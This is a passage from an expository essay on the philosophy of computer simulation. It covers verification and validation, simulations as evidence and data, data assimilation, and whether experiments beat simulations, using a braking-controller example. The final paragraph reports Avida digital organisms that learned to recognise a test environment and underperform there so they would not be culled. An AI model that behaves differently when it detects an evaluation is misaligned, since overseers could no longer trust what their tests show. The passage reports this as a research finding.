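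Buzzoni's objection to the practice thesis is harder to answer. Neither the engineer nor the computer consciously moves from premises to conclusion during a run, so Beisbart has to explain how else anyone could be carrying out the argument. He borrows the extended mind hypothesis of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, according to which a person and her pocket calculator can form one thinking system, and says that the engineer and her computer reason through the argument together. Buzzoni replies that if a computer can be part of the mind, so can laboratory equipment, and then simulating and experimenting no longer differ in principle. Beisbart could give up the practice thesis without much loss. He concedes that it may be true only if one stretches the notion of reasoning a little, and his claim about justification rests on the reconstruction thesis, which doesn't depend on a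 theory of the mind.

The two agree on the point that matters for testing. Buzzoni holds that the experimenter interacts causally with the object only in a real experiment, whereas contact with reality in a simulation always goes through models, "to which real objects may or may not correspond". He also reads Beisbart's later proposal, that simulations can model possible experiments, as a change of mind. But the proposal is compatible with Beisbart's earlier view, because the braking run can be an argument about what would happen in a track test that nobody has carried out.

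### Does simulation raise new philosophical problems?

If a simulation run is a derivation, one might expect philosophers to have met its problems before. Frigg and Reiss defend that conclusion in *The Philosophy of Simulation* (2009) against writers who had announced a new philosophy of science. They accept that computers changed science but doubt that simulations raise new kinds of philosophical questions.

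Frigg and Reiss argue that if simulators create artificial worlds, so do biologists who study smoking in mice and engineers who put a scale model of a wing into a wind tunnel. Both study a stand-in and then draw conclusions about something else. Frigg and Reiss also argue that using a computer does not change how an equation relates to the world. Their example is a pendulum with a hinged arm. A physicist can solve the equation of motion on paper while the hinge is locked, but needs a computer once it moves freely. The symbols for angle, position and momentum mean the same in both cases. If a mathematician found a way to solve the harder equation on paper, nobody would have to reinterpret it.

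Their central argument divides the reliability of a simulation into two questions: whether the computed answer is close enough to the true solution of the equations, and whether the equations represent the target correctly. They regard the first as a matter for mathematicians and the second as a question that people faced with every model long before computers. In the braking car example, the gap between 30 and 25 m is purely numerical, while the gap between 25 and 50 m comes from the equation itself, so an engineer solving it by hand would have made the same error.

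Winsberg had argued that simulation does need its own epistemology, an account of how people justify its results, because knowledge from simulations is downward, motley and autonomous. It is downward because modellers usually start from an accepted theory and work towards a particular case, while philosophers of science have mostly asked how observations support theories. It is motley because the results also depend on approximations, programming tricks, hardware and sometimes fictions, such as artificial viscosity, which treats a fluid as far thicker than it is. It is autonomous because people simulate where observations are scarce, so they cannot justify a result entirely by comparing it with observations.

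Frigg and Reiss find all three features in models that need no computer. Physicists who calculate on paper also simplify, idealise and add terms that no theory supplied. The features also don't make a result credible by themselves. Real business cycle models, which economists use to explain booms and recessions, have all three, but economists don't generally trust them. Winsberg answered in 2009 that simulation is new because the three features occur together in it. Parker, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, added that the features suit physics better than fields whose models, like Schelling's, don't start from an established theory.

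The combination accurately describes the position of someone who has to approve a braking system, and whether it is new matters little to her. Before release there are no crashes with the new controller to compare the program with, so much of her confidence has to come from the way the program was built. Newton's laws are beyond reasonable doubt for cars, but the program also contains a tyre model, an assumed delay in the brakes and a step length, and the evidence for Newton's laws does not justify any of these. Frigg and Reiss grant that simulation raises its own question about how much of a theory's credibility survives when modellers rewrite its equations for a computer.

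### When the two checks cannot be kept apart

This view depends on separating whether the program solves the equations correctly (verification) from whether the equations describe the target well enough (validation). Winsberg replies that modellers of complex systems often can't separate the two. Nobody has the solution to their equations, so they can't show that the computed answer is close to it. Instead, they test the equations and the program together by comparing the output with known facts about the target.

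A package can pass such a test because its errors cancel out. If a damp road allows a deceleration of 6.67 m/s², a car needs 30 m to stop from 20 m/s. The engineer's program wrongly assumes 8 m/s², which shortens the distance by 5 m, but its half-second time steps add 5 m, so it also returns 30 m. Because this matches the road data, she applies the program to a car on a motorway at 36 m/s (130 km/h). The program returns 90 m, but the car needs 97 m. If she had shortened the steps to 0.1 seconds, the result at 20 m/s would have dropped to 26 m. The program would have solved its equations more accurately but matched the road data less closely, and she might well have undone the change.

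Frigg and Reiss concede that this is a new difficulty for modelling. If a model solved on paper disagrees with the data and the algebra is correct, its assumptions must be at fault, but if a simulation disagrees, the fault may lie in the assumptions, the calculation or both. They see this as a version of the problem named after the physicist Pierre Duhem, that a failed test counts against a whole group of assumptions without showing which one is false.

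The engineer modelling the braking car can avoid Winsberg's objection by fixing the step length before she compares her answer with the car's behaviour on the road. The objection is stronger for climate models, because modellers sometimes choose equations that cancel errors in the calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an example that the philosopher Johannes Lenhard examined in 2007. Early simulations of the global atmosphere broke down after some weeks of simulated weather because small errors from the grid built up. In the 1960s the meteorologist Akio Arakawa found a new way to compute how moving air carries its own rotation along. His formula, the Arakawa operator, keeps the total energy of the computed flow constant in this part of the calculation, and long runs that used it remained stable.

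On Winsberg's account, modellers in such work adjust the model and the method of calculation together until the combination performs well, somewhat as one calibrates a new instrument. The Arakawa operator is perhaps not the cleanest example. It conserves energy, but so do the exact equations for frictionless flow, so one can regard it simply as a better way of solving them. Lenhard, as Grünke reports, argues more generally that there is no finished program to verify until modellers have set its adjustable parameters, which they do partly to make it follow the equations and partly to make it fit the target. Morrison disagrees, and maintains that researchers usually check the program against the equations and against the target one after the other, and can tell the two checks apart in both concept and method.

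Frigg and Reiss accept that the same people may do both at once. They still want both questions asked, because simulations are meant to reach cases for which there are no data, and the example of the driver on the damp motorway shows why. The Encyclopedia objects that whether a computed answer is close enough to be useful is a practical question, not a purely mathematical one. That is true, but it does little to weaken their view, since they had already allowed that the use decides what counts as close enough. An error of one metre is harmless if the obstacle is 40 m away but ruins the prediction if it is 25.5 m away. Once the engineer has decided what error she can tolerate, she can find out by calculation alone whether the program stays within it, but she has to measure the deceleration that the road allows.

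## Views between the two: indirect evidence, instruments and surrogate experiments

Wendy Parker (2020), who had earlier described simulation studies as experiments on computers, argues in *Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation* that a simulation result can be indirect evidence about the world. A weather program only works out what follows from its equations and recent observations, but someone who reads its forecast of a hot day has good reason to expect heat. Parker tries to account for both facts. If a run merely carries out an argument, as Beisbart holds, its result looks like a prediction, which is something people seek evidence for, but meteorologists and their readers use forecasts as evidence.

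### Evidence that evidence exists

Parker tries the idea out on two very different accounts of evidence. On the first, a fact is evidence for a hypothesis if it is a good indication of it, meaning that the fact would probably hold if the hypothesis were true and probably not if it were false. Nobody has to be aware of the connection. An unusual set of symptoms indicates a disease even if no doctor ever discovers that the disease exists. The second account is Bayesian and depends on what a particular person knows. A fact e is evidence for a hypothesis h, for her, if learning e should raise the probability that she gives to h. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability:

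p(h|e) = p(e|h) × p(h) / p(e)

Here p(h) is her probability for h before she learns e, p(e|h) is the probability of e if h is true, and p(e) is how probable she thought e was overall. A symptom can therefore be evidence of a disease for a patient who knows that the disease makes the symptom more likely, but not for one who doesn't.

On both accounts, a result can be evidence if the simulation system is reliable. Parker uses "system" to mean the whole procedure as implemented, from estimating the starting conditions to running the program and turning the output into claims about the world. A system is reliable in a domain of application to the extent that most of the results it would give there are true, or accurate enough for the user. For example, a system may predict the next day's highest temperature at Heathrow airport very well for a year, but do much worse for all the major airports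 of Europe over five years.

Parker imagines Jane learning from a comparison website that a certain system nearly always predicts her city's temperature to within a few degrees. Today the system gives 22 °C for tomorrow. "It will be around 22 °C tomorrow" is a prediction that nobody has observed to be true. But Jane has observed that the system gave 22 °C, and given the system's record, that observation should make her more confident in the prediction.

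Jane is like a patient whose pathologist tells him his liver tumour is benign. The patient hasn't seen the medical evidence and might not be able to interpret it. If the pathologist is very reliable, though, his word shows that such evidence exists and that it supports the diagnosis. Parker calls the pathologist's word higher-order evidence. First-order evidence bears directly on a hypothesis, as drops of water on an office window bear on whether it is raining. In Jane's case, the first-order evidence is the recent observations from which the forecast started. The forecast stands in for those observations, just as a simulated braking run stands in for the friction measurements and brake tests on which the program is based.

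Parker admits that the distinction between first-order and higher-order evidence is unclear in some cases. A bathroom scale that points to 60 kg seems to give first-order evidence of someone's weight, but it also indicates that a plate inside the scale has moved by a certain amount. One could reserve the term "higher-order" for results inferred or calculated from other facts. The pathologist's verdict and the forecast would then clearly qualify, as would an answer worked out with pencil and paper.

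Nobody should therefore count a simulation result as separate from the evidence it is based on. A patient who hears a pathologist's diagnosis and then reads the laboratory report it was based on does not have two independent reasons to believe the diagnosis. Likewise, if two braking simulations take the road's friction from the same table, their agreement can't show that the table is right.

### Who can learn something new

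Parker agrees that a simulation model contains no information about the world beyond what is implicit in its assumptions, but she denies that everyone who uses the model already has that information. She sets a demanding standard for new knowledge: it is genuinely new only if what the person knew before did not already justify it, and anything that follows mathematically from what the person knew counts as justified. Someone who knows that he is 1.8 m tall and weighs 75.5 kg, and who knows the formula for body mass index, learns nothing genuinely new when he calculates that his is about 23.3.

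In one of her examples, a meteorologist called Sam advises a city on heat warnings. A forecasting system that he did not build predicts 41 °C in two days. Sam understands the general theory but not the specialist parts of the model, and he may not have seen the recent observations. But he has checked how well the system predicts summer temperatures in his city. His earlier knowledge did not justify expecting 41 °C, so if he comes to know it from the forecast, this knowledge is new to him.

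Sarah, an astrophysicist, wonders whether an undiscovered planet could explain why icy bodies beyond Neptune tend to have a certain orbital parameter near zero. She writes down Newtonian equations that she has good reason to trust, programs them herself, and finds that many of the simulated bodies show the pattern when she includes a planet of a certain mass and orbit. Parker calls this knowledge only psychologically new, because it follows from equations that Sarah already accepted, but it can still be just as valuable.

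Sarah's runs also bear on the bolder claim that the planet exists, because they show that it would explain a pattern astronomers have already observed. But Sarah already knew about the pattern, so p(e) is close to 1, and since p(e|h) cannot exceed 1, Bayes' theorem makes p(h|e) hardly higher than p(h). Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. One proposed solution is to use the value she would have given p(e) before anyone discovered the pattern. The observed bodies are then the evidence for the planet, and the simulation shows that they support it.

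In fields such as climate science, knowledge is spread over so many specialists that perhaps nobody is in Sarah's position, and every one of them could learn something new from the same run. This seems a good answer to the claim that simulation only tells people what they already know. In the braking example, the engineer who measured the friction and wrote the tyre model resembles Sarah. A colleague who receives only the figure of 31.3 m is more like the patient and needs to know how often the program is right. Parker concedes that people often can't find this out, because they lack data from the conditions that interest them. She thinks scientists may therefore rarely gain outright knowledge from simulation, although they may quite often gain weak evidence.

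### How much a result should change a belief

The likelihood ratio measures how strong a piece of evidence is. It is how much more probable a result is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a simulator sorts braking controllers into safe and unsafe designs. It reports "safe" for 95% of the safe designs and for 10% of the unsafe ones, so the ratio for a "safe" report is 0.95/0.10 = 9.5. In terms of odds, Bayes' theorem becomes a simple multiplication:

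odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

An engineer who thinks a design is as likely to be safe as not starts at odds of 1 to 1. After a "safe" report, her odds are 9.5 to 1, or a probability of about 90%. Counting gives the same result. Out of 100 safe and 100 unsafe designs, the simulator passes 95 safe and 10 unsafe ones, so 95 of the 105 that pass are safe.

| Belief that the design is safe, before the report | After "safe", if 10% of unsafe designs pass | After "safe", if 25% of unsafe designs pass |
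|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | 30% |
| 50% | 90% | 79% |
| 90% | 99% | 97% |

The two rates have to come from outside the simulation, because the program gives the same output whether or not a design it passes is safe. Estimating them requires designs whose safety is known from another source, such as track tests or crash records. Designs known to be unsafe may be hard to find. If the engineers have 20 of them and the simulator passes two, they would estimate that it passes 10% of unsafe designs. But a simulator that passes a quarter of all unsafe designs would pass two or fewer of the 20 about one time in eleven, and its ratio would be only 3.8.

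The engineers must also decide which past designs are comparable. Error rates from controllers that use radar may not hold for one that relies on cameras. Parker mentions a general form of this difficulty, which philosophers call the reference class problem. A forecasting process may have one level of reliability for London, another for London in winter, and a third for London after a particular kind of weather. A narrower class has a more relevant record but contains fewer cases.

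### Can a computed number be data?

Some philosophers go further than Parker and count certain simulation outputs as empirical data. Their claim depends largely on how they define data. *Mimicking Relations of Simulations in Empirical Science* calls "simulated data" an oxymoron, because the Latin *datum* means something given and nature does not give us the consequences of computer code. It adds that empirical scientists still use such data widely. The philosopher Paul Humphreys defines data as values of variables. Simulation outputs fit this definition, and the remaining question is what the outputs are about.

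Durán and Arnold (2013), in *Computer Simulations and the Changing Face of Scientific Experimentation*, summarise Humphreys's answer, which is to trace where the data came from and what engineers did to them. He is especially interested in what he calls causal-computational instruments, such as the CT scanner. X-rays cross the body in many directions, detectors register how much of each beam gets through, and a computer works out how strongly each point inside absorbs them. In a simplified body made of four squares, two above and two below, a beam through the upper row might lose 3 units, one through the lower row 7, one down the left column 4, and one from the upper left to the lower right 5. The upper squares must then absorb 1 and 2 units, and the lower ones 3 and 4. These four numbers are about the body because the computer derived them from readings the body caused, even though no detector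 measured any square on its own.

Lusk (2016), in *Computer simulation and the features of novel empirical data*, extends this sort of reasoning to some simulations. He is answering what he calls the causal separation argument, which holds that empirical data must result from a causal connection with the target, and that a simulation's outputs can't be empirical because it has no contact with its target. Lusk accepts that data need such a connection but points out that most measurements have it only indirectly. Measuring a plank with a ruler compares one length with another, but someone reading a thermometer observes the height of a column of mercury and infers the temperature using the manufacturer's scale. The temperature counts as empirical because the mercury was in contact with what was being measured and because tests have shown the inference to be accurate. A simulation that starts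 from measured values can meet both conditions, so anyone who rejects its outputs for lack of direct contact must also reject thermometer readings.

He gives the same kind of answer to the objection that such outputs are never new. If nothing that follows from existing information is new, then a temperature inferred from the height of the mercury isn't new either. One could reply that reading the mercury is part of measuring the temperature, but then measuring the starting values is equally part of the simulation study.

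Lusk's conditions exclude simulations without measured inputs and those whose accuracy and uncertainty can't be assessed, which he thinks is often the case. His best example of a simulation that meets the conditions, taken from Giere, calculates the past positions of the planets from current observations.

The braking equation shows both the appeal and the limits of his view. Suppose a crash investigator finds 24.7 m of skid marks on a surface with a measured friction coefficient of 1.02, and the car came to rest where the marks end. Solving d = v²/(2μg) for the speed v, she gets 22.2 m/s, or 80 km/h. This reasonably counts as measuring the car's speed. If she knows only that the coefficient lies between 0.9 and 1.1, she can report a speed between 75 and 83 km/h. The manufacturer's all-software run relies on the same equation, but its engineers chose the speed of 80 km/h. Because there was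 no car, the run did not produce data about one by Lusk's own conditions.

Arnold, by contrast, tentatively proposes that measurement works by inferring a cause from its effect, as Durán and Arnold report. The investigator's calculation fits this pattern because the car's speed caused the marks. A program that uses a measured speed to calculate where the car will stop doesn't fit it, because it works from cause to effect, although Lusk could accept its output as data. In this case Arnold's proposal is closer to ordinary usage, because it is odd to speak of data about a stop that hasn't happened yet.

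### Weather records made partly by a model

In *Computer Simulation, Measurement and Data Assimilation* (2015), Parker agrees with Giere that a simulation by itself does not measure its target, but argues that it can be part of a measurement. Her main example is data assimilation, which meteorologists regularly use to merge observations with a model's forecast. They need it because a weather model requires a starting value for every variable at every point of its grid, and observations leave large gaps.

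In the simplest case, involving one temperature, suppose the model forecasts 20 °C with an uncertainty of 2 degrees, a thermometer reads 23 °C with an uncertainty of 1 degree, and the two errors are independent. The best combination weights each value by one over the square of its uncertainty, which gives (20/4 + 23/1)/(1/4 + 1) = 22.4 °C. Its uncertainty is about 0.9 degrees, smaller than either source's.

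A method called 4D-Var does something similar for a whole stretch of time. Parker explains it with a swinging pendulum:

1. Observers record the pendulum's position and velocity at several moments, with some error.
2. A simulation that starts from an earlier observation forecasts the same quantities for the same moments.
3. The program calculates a cost, which rises the further a candidate path lies from the observations and from the first forecast's starting values. Values with a smaller uncertainty count for more.
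4. The program shifts the starting values in the direction that lowers the cost most, runs the simulation again, and repeats this until the cost stops falling.

The final path satisfies the model's equations throughout and, if all goes well, fits the observations and the forecast better than any other path that satisfies them.

One day in 1985, a fault at a telecommunications centre blocked many observations from North Africa. The assimilation filled the gap with information from the forecast, and the resulting map showed a prominent vortex in the wind. Satellite observations not used in the assimilation confirmed the vortex.

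Climate scientists also apply these methods to decades of old observations. They call this reanalysis, and often refer to the results simply as observations. One reanalysis goes back to 1871 and uses no thermometer readings over land, only surface pressure. Gilbert Compo and colleagues found that it shows much the same warming over land in the twentieth century as the thermometers do. This partly simulated dataset therefore gives impressive support for the warming, which badly placed thermometers cannot explain.

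But Parker regards data assimilation as a measuring practice still under development, because nobody can yet calibrate it properly. There is no accurate three-dimensional record of the atmosphere to compare the results with, and modellers don't understand the model's errors well enough to correct for each of them. Compo and colleagues found that their results differed from the thermometer records by somewhat more than the stated uncertainties allowed. Specialists in measurement are still discussing the border between measuring and simulating. Giordani and Mari (2026), in *Measurement and simulation*, propose a framework for analysing the structure of both.

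### Surrogate experiments and instruments

The philosopher Florian Boge argued in 2019 that simulations follow the logic of arguments but that people don't use them, or learn from them, as they do from arguments. He calls them surrogate experiments, in which the researcher knowingly experiments on a system other than the one she wants to learn about, because the two are connected in a way she can exploit. Beisbart, by contrast, thinks that a simulation can stand in for an experiment without being one. The difference matters little for the braking run, since on either view the engineer still has to show that what happens in her program corresponds to what happens on the road.

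In *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments*, Ramón Alvarado rejects both comparisons and argues that simulations are instruments, like telescopes and thermometers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that a model can exist as a description on paper, while a simulation has to run on a machine. He also distinguishes a simulation from the experiment in which scientists use it, as one would with a microscope. A simulation that misrepresents its target is still a simulation, just as an inaccurate thermometer is still a thermometer. If he is right, scientists should refine and calibrate a new program for some time before they rely on it, as they do with any new instrument.

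This counts against trusting a program merely because competent people built it. Some philosophers had argued that we may rely on simulations much as we rely on our senses or on what others tell us, without first collecting evidence that they work. Symons and Alvarado (2019), in *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation*, reply that trust should rest on empirical evidence, good engineering practice and established theory. The Encyclopedia reports their argument that trust in experts and their methods does not automatically carry over to the devices they build. Sound mathematical rules are not enough reason to trust a mathematician, who may apply them incorrectly. Sound theory is likewise not enough reason to trust a program, because approximations, code and hardware come between the theory and the output. The objection does not apply to Parker's pathologist, because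 the patient relies on the pathologist's own reliability, or to Jane, who consulted the forecasting system's own record.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, offer a more permissive view, which they call computational reliabilism. No one can follow every step of a large simulation, but they hold that people may trust its results if a reliable process produced them. They accept signs of reliability such as sound methods, the competence of the experts and the research culture in which those experts work. It is difficult, however, to show that the process is reliable. The Encyclopedia cites an argument by John Symons and Jack Horner that software errors are not spread evenly, although statistical sampling assumes they are. A fault in one branch of the code may have no effect until an unusual input reaches that branch. For example, a braking program could give a thousand correct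 answers for summer roads and still contain a mistake that matters only below freezing. Even a program with only 27 independent yes-or-no branches has 2²⁷, or about 134 million, possible paths, too many to test one by one.

### Would a false claim have shown up?

A good record can also mislead if the tests were too easy to pass. Parker (2008), in *Computer simulation through an error-statistical lens*, applies the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test to simulation. A simulation tests a hypothesis severely if it would probably have given a different result had the hypothesis been false. The Encyclopedia quotes Parker's complaint that much evaluation of simulation models amounts to "little more than side-by-side comparison of simulation output and observational data". She would like a catalogue of the typical errors in simulations, with ways to check for each.

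A match with data can hide errors, as it did for the damp-road program, whose two errors cancelled out. The match was not a severe test of the friction value, since a wrong value passed. Shortening the steps would have been a better test, because it would have shown that the agreement depended on the step length. A real stop from motorway speed would also have been a better test.

Severity also matters for claims about the controller itself, such as the claim that the real controller processes its signals as quickly as the all-software run assumed. The program would have printed 31.3 m whether or not this was true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result should not change anyone's belief in the claim. A simulator's ratio of 9.5 over many earlier designs does not apply here if none of those designs had the extra delay that the in-the-loop test revealed, because the error rates behind that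 ratio then come from the wrong reference class.

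## Does it matter whether the real system is run?

The in-the-loop test exposed the extra delay because the controller on the bench was the real one. Many scientists and engineers would conclude from such cases that, when both are possible, it is generally better to test the real thing than a model of it. Philosophers disagree about whether this is true, and those who accept it disagree about why.

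### The argument from shared material

The philosopher Francesco Guala and the economist Mary Morgan defended the rule by appealing to what the objects studied are made of. The participants in an economics experiment are people, like the buyers and sellers outside the laboratory, whereas a simulated market contains only numbers that stand for people. Morgan says that an experiment reproduces a part of the world and a simulation only represents it. Parke, who calls this view the materiality thesis, quotes her claim that "ontological equivalence provides epistemological power", which means that the inference from object to target is stronger when both are made of the same stuff.

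Guala argues that running the real system matters because it allows black-boxing, which means letting the system produce a result without having to know or model how it does so. Suppose an engineer wants to know how far a car skids on a certain stretch of asphalt. If she brakes a car there, the tires and the asphalt produce the stopping distance, and she needs no theory of how they grip. If she simulates the stop, she has to supply a friction coefficient, and perhaps a rule for how it changes with speed and heat, and any of these additional assumptions could be wrong.

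Wendy Parker, who regards simulation studies as material experiments, and Eric Winsberg both replied that similarity matters only in the respects relevant to the question being studied. A tank of moist air in a laboratory is made of the same material as the atmosphere, but a weather model is better for predicting tomorrow's rain.

Parke adds that it can be unclear how to measure material similarity. A chemist who studies a sample of uranium to learn about uranium has a great deal of it, someone who studies mice to learn about humans has less, and someone who studies plastic mice has very little. The twelve flasks of *E. coli* have no single place on this scale, because their material supports one of the conclusions drawn from them but is irrelevant to another. In three of the populations, the mutation rate rose a hundredfold within 10,000 generations, because genes that hamper DNA repair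 spread along with useful mutations that happened to be linked to them. The biologists suggested that the same thing might happen in disease-causing *E. coli* and *Salmonella*, and the close kinship of the bacteria supports that inference. In one population, the average cell size stayed level for 300 generations, grew by more than a quarter over the next 100, and then levelled off again. The biologists suggested that rare useful mutations in a constant environment might explain similar jumps in the fossil record. That inference depends on the environment and the rarity of the mutations, and the biologists never specified what the fossil organisms were made of.

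Parke therefore thinks the better method depends on the case. For example, chemists know enough about bonding to compute how the angles in DNA's backbone change when one atom replaces another, and in her view they would learn nothing more about this from a laboratory experiment.

### Gold foil before anyone knew the atom

Roush agrees with the critics that the materiality thesis is false, but she thinks the superiority of experiment never depended on it. The weather example compares a simulation with the experiments that people are able to do. Nobody can experiment on a whole atmosphere or a black hole, but this does not show that such an experiment would tell us less than a simulation. Comparing a simulation of a familiar system with an experiment on an obscure one is also unfair. In a fair comparison, the simulator and the experimenter investigate the same question with the same background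 knowledge, equal skill and whatever tools they need. Parker had doubted that anyone could make such a comparison, because nobody can perform the same intervention on a computer and on a piece of the world. Roush answers that the investigators need equal knowledge, not the same materials.

Her example is a set of experiments that Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden published in 1909 and 1910. They shot alpha particles at thin gold foil and used a screen that flashes when hit to see where the particles went. Physicists already knew that an alpha particle is a helium atom without its electrons, with a charge of +2 and about 8,000 times the mass of an electron. They also knew that atoms contain electrons and are electrically neutral, so atoms had to contain positive charge too, but they did not know where it was. In the leading model, J. J. Thomson's, it was spread evenly through the atom. Some of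 the alpha particles came almost straight back, and in 1911 Ernest Rutherford explained this by proposing that atoms have a small, heavy nucleus.

Suppose a researcher in 1909 had a modern computer but only the knowledge of the time, and wanted to use a simulation to find out how gold foil scatters alpha particles. She could program the particles' mass, speed and charge, and the law by which charges repel each other, but she wouldn't know how to represent the atom.

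A short calculation with modern values shows how much depends on it. Assume the positive charge is spread evenly through a ball of radius R, and ignore the electrons. An alpha particle aimed straight at the centre needs an energy of 3kQq/(2R) to reach it, where Q and q are the charges of the ball and the particle and k is the constant in Coulomb's law. Suppose the particle has an energy of 5 million electronvolts (MeV).

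| Assumed radius of the positive charge in gold | Energy needed to reach the centre | What the simulated particle does |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ m, roughly the whole atom | 0.0034 MeV | Flies through |
| 10⁻¹⁴ m, a small nucleus | 34 MeV | Turns back |

A person who simulates the experiment gets whichever answer she builds in. If she picks a radius arbitrarily, the output is not evidence about real atoms. If she picks the one that makes the particles bounce as they really do, she is relying on Geiger and Marsden's result. She can also run the program for many different radii, which Roush calls a fine thing to do, but then she is only working out what models imply, as Thomson and Rutherford did on paper. She would not learn from any of these runs what alpha particles do when they hit real gold.

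Geiger and Marsden did not know the radius either, but the gold atoms' actual structure determined how they deflected the particles. The two men only needed to know that the foil was made of atoms, that it was thin enough for a particle to meet just a few of them, and that the flashes showed where the particles landed. Because they had assumed nothing about where the charge was, other physicists could use their result to test rival models of the atom.

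In symbols, let the result be y = f(k, u), where k now stands for everything the investigators know and u for what they don't. The experimenter gets y by running the system, without needing to know u or the full form of f. The simulator must supply a value for u before she can compute anything. She therefore needs to know more than the experimenter does to get the answer, and Roush says that simulation is always "one step behind" in this sense.

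Black-boxing settled only how gold scatters alpha particles. It left some room for argument about the structure of the atom, because Thomson's model could also produce the rebounds if the whole atom were extremely small, and nobody had yet measured its radius. Roush notes that physicists largely ignored Rutherford's paper at first, and that he began deriving further predictions from his model to persuade them. A safety engineer, by contrast, can often approve or reject a controller once she knows how it behaves, even if she can't yet explain why.

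### What the object must share with the target

Roush's thesis covers only determinate questions about the actual world, such as how a given foil scatters particles or where a particular hurricane will go. It does not cover simulations used to explore a topic, find out what is possible, try out a design or prepare an experiment. She sets two further conditions.

The answer must depend on something unknown, and the experimenter must be able to interpret the result without knowing it. The distribution of charge in gold meets both conditions. An unknown magnetic field beside the foil would fail the second, because it could bend the particles' paths and make the flashes misleading. An experimenter with the skill that Roush assumes would check for such a field.

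The object must also be the same kind of thing as the target, in a sense that justifies expecting the unknown feature to be the same in both. This condition replaces Guala's requirement that the two share a material. Rubber can form a tyre or a ball, so we can predict little about how two things will roll from knowing that both are rubber. General similarity doesn't help much either. Roush compares green jadeite, lavender jadeite and green nephrite. The two green stones look more alike, but the lavender stone is a better guide to the density of green jadeite because it is the same mineral.

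Chemical elements are the best case, since all gold atoms (leaving isotopes aside) share the same intrinsic properties, including undiscovered ones. Members of most other kinds vary more. Human livers do not all react to a drug in the same way, so a trial may have to define its kind more narrowly, for instance as men between 40 and 55 with hepatitis. In other cases a broader kind may be enough. Mice and humans may be similar enough as mammals for a test of a particular poison on mice to apply to humans, but researchers have to show this for each poison.

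Manufactured goods can qualify too, which matters most for safety testing. Roush discusses a type of car tyre whose rubber may be a trade secret. Independent testers can rate every tyre of that type by driving on a few samples, because the factory makes them all the same way. They could not simulate the tyre, because they don't know what is in it.

In the braking controller test, the same reasoning applies only to the parts that the engineers actually ran. The controller on the bench has the same circuits and program as those that will go into the cars, so its processing time is good evidence of theirs. If the manufacturer later changes the software, applying the old bench test to the new controller requires further argument. The test doesn't provide the same kind of evidence about the tyres, because the engineers only modelled them.

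Simulation can still show which unknown matters. In the all-software run, the car stopped two metres short of the obstacle, and at 22.2 m/s it covers two metres in 0.09 seconds. An engineer who varies the controller's delay in the program will find that adding more than 0.09 seconds causes a collision. She still doesn't know the real delay, but she has a good reason to measure it and knows how precise the measurement needs to be.

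### Where the advantage disappears

Roush concedes that a simulation is just as good as an experiment if nothing unknown affects the answer. One example is calculating the stopping distance of a car whose speed, delay and constant deceleration are all known. She adds that we may know enough without knowing that we do. An experiment can then serve as an independent check, even if the simulation was already right. The engineers who wrote the wrong processing time into their program presumably thought they knew the right one.

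Protein folding falls between the clear cases. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and when Roush wrote, no experiment could follow the atoms closely enough to capture the intermediate shapes of faster-folding proteins. Researchers instead compute these shapes by solving Newton's equations for the atoms in very small steps. They know a lot about each atom, but not exactly what forces arise when thousands of them interact in water. They therefore propose a set of forces and compare the output with others' measurements, such as the speed of folding and the final shape. If these match, they infer that the forces and the intermediate shapes are about right. Roush thinks this inference could become so strong that nobody would need the experiment, but only because experiments had confirmed the simulation on so many other points. She says scientists in the field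 show no doubt that watching the real atoms would be better evidence if it were possible.

Adjusting a model until it fits measurements is called calibration, and it complicates the contrast between the two methods. *Simulation and Calibration*, an article in *Philosophy of Science*, discusses how modellers use calibration to reduce their uncertainty about unknown parameters. It argues that calibration changes a simulation's standing as a source of knowledge, and that the calibrated simulation's results are physically meaningful. This seems right. Suppose an engineer doesn't know the friction on a road, but measures that a car braking from 80 km/h stops in 31.5 m once the brakes have taken hold. The braking equation then gives a friction coefficient of 0.80. Her program can use this to predict that a stop from 60 km/h takes 17.7 m, and that prediction rests partly on a measurement made on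 the real road.

But a calibrated parameter may compensate for something the modeller left out. If the road climbs by 5% and she has ignored the slope, the true coefficient is only about 0.75. On a level stretch of the same surface, a stop from 80 km/h takes 33.6 m, two metres more than her program predicts. She could have detected the error with one more measurement, because the same stop downhill would have taken 36 m. *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2*, a collection of engineering papers, describes a similar approach to model-based certification. Engineers compare many predictions with a family of measurements, both to narrow down the imprecise parameters and to estimate the error caused by missing physics.

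Calibration does not refute Roush's argument, because the added knowledge comes from running the real system. A physicist who calibrated a model of the atom on Geiger and Marsden's data could predict the scattering at other speeds, but she would no longer be relying only on the knowledge of 1909. Calibration does make the argument less decisive in practice, because engineers usually have a program that already incorporates the results of earlier real tests. When they choose between that program and another real test, they have to ask whether anything that affects the new case was absent from the earlier tests.

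Roush admits that people rarely face a choice in which everything else is equal, but she thinks the principle matters because it shows what we lose when an experiment becomes impossible. Since smallpox was eradicated in 1980, people have repeatedly proposed destroying the last official stocks of the virus. Researchers have identified medically useful studies that need the virus itself, because they don't know enough about it to simulate it. Destroying it would rule out those studies, as well as answers to questions nobody has thought of yet. The risk of an escape may still outweigh these losses, but people who treated simulation as an equal substitute would leave them out of the decision.

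Roush and Parke disagree less than they seem to, since both prefer a real sample when people know too little to simulate. Parke objects to judging a study by its label, while Roush thinks the label is informative once her conditions hold. An engineer can accept both views and, when a report is labelled "simulation", ask who supplied the value of each factor that affects the answer and how they knew it.

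### Surprise

Morgan also argues that experiments can reveal things that simulations can't. She says a simulation can surprise the economists who built it, but only an experiment can confound them. Economists set the limits on what their model can do, so they can trace even a startling result back to the model and explain it. People in a laboratory, however, may behave in ways that the economists' theories don't allow for at all.

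Parke argues that both experiments and simulations can surprise researchers, either through behaviour that emerges unexpectedly during a study or through mechanisms that were in the object all along without anyone knowing. Her example from experiment is a study in which physicists collided atoms to make a heavy form of magnesium and also found aluminium-42, which nobody had thought could exist. Her example from simulation is Avida, a program in which small pieces of code copy themselves, mutate and compete for computing time. Researchers using Avida wanted a population that could not adapt, so they ran a copy of every new mutant in a separate test environment and killed the mutants that did better there. The population kept adapting because the digital organisms had evolved a way to recognise the test environment's inputs and performed worse when they received them, so the researchers did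 not kill them.

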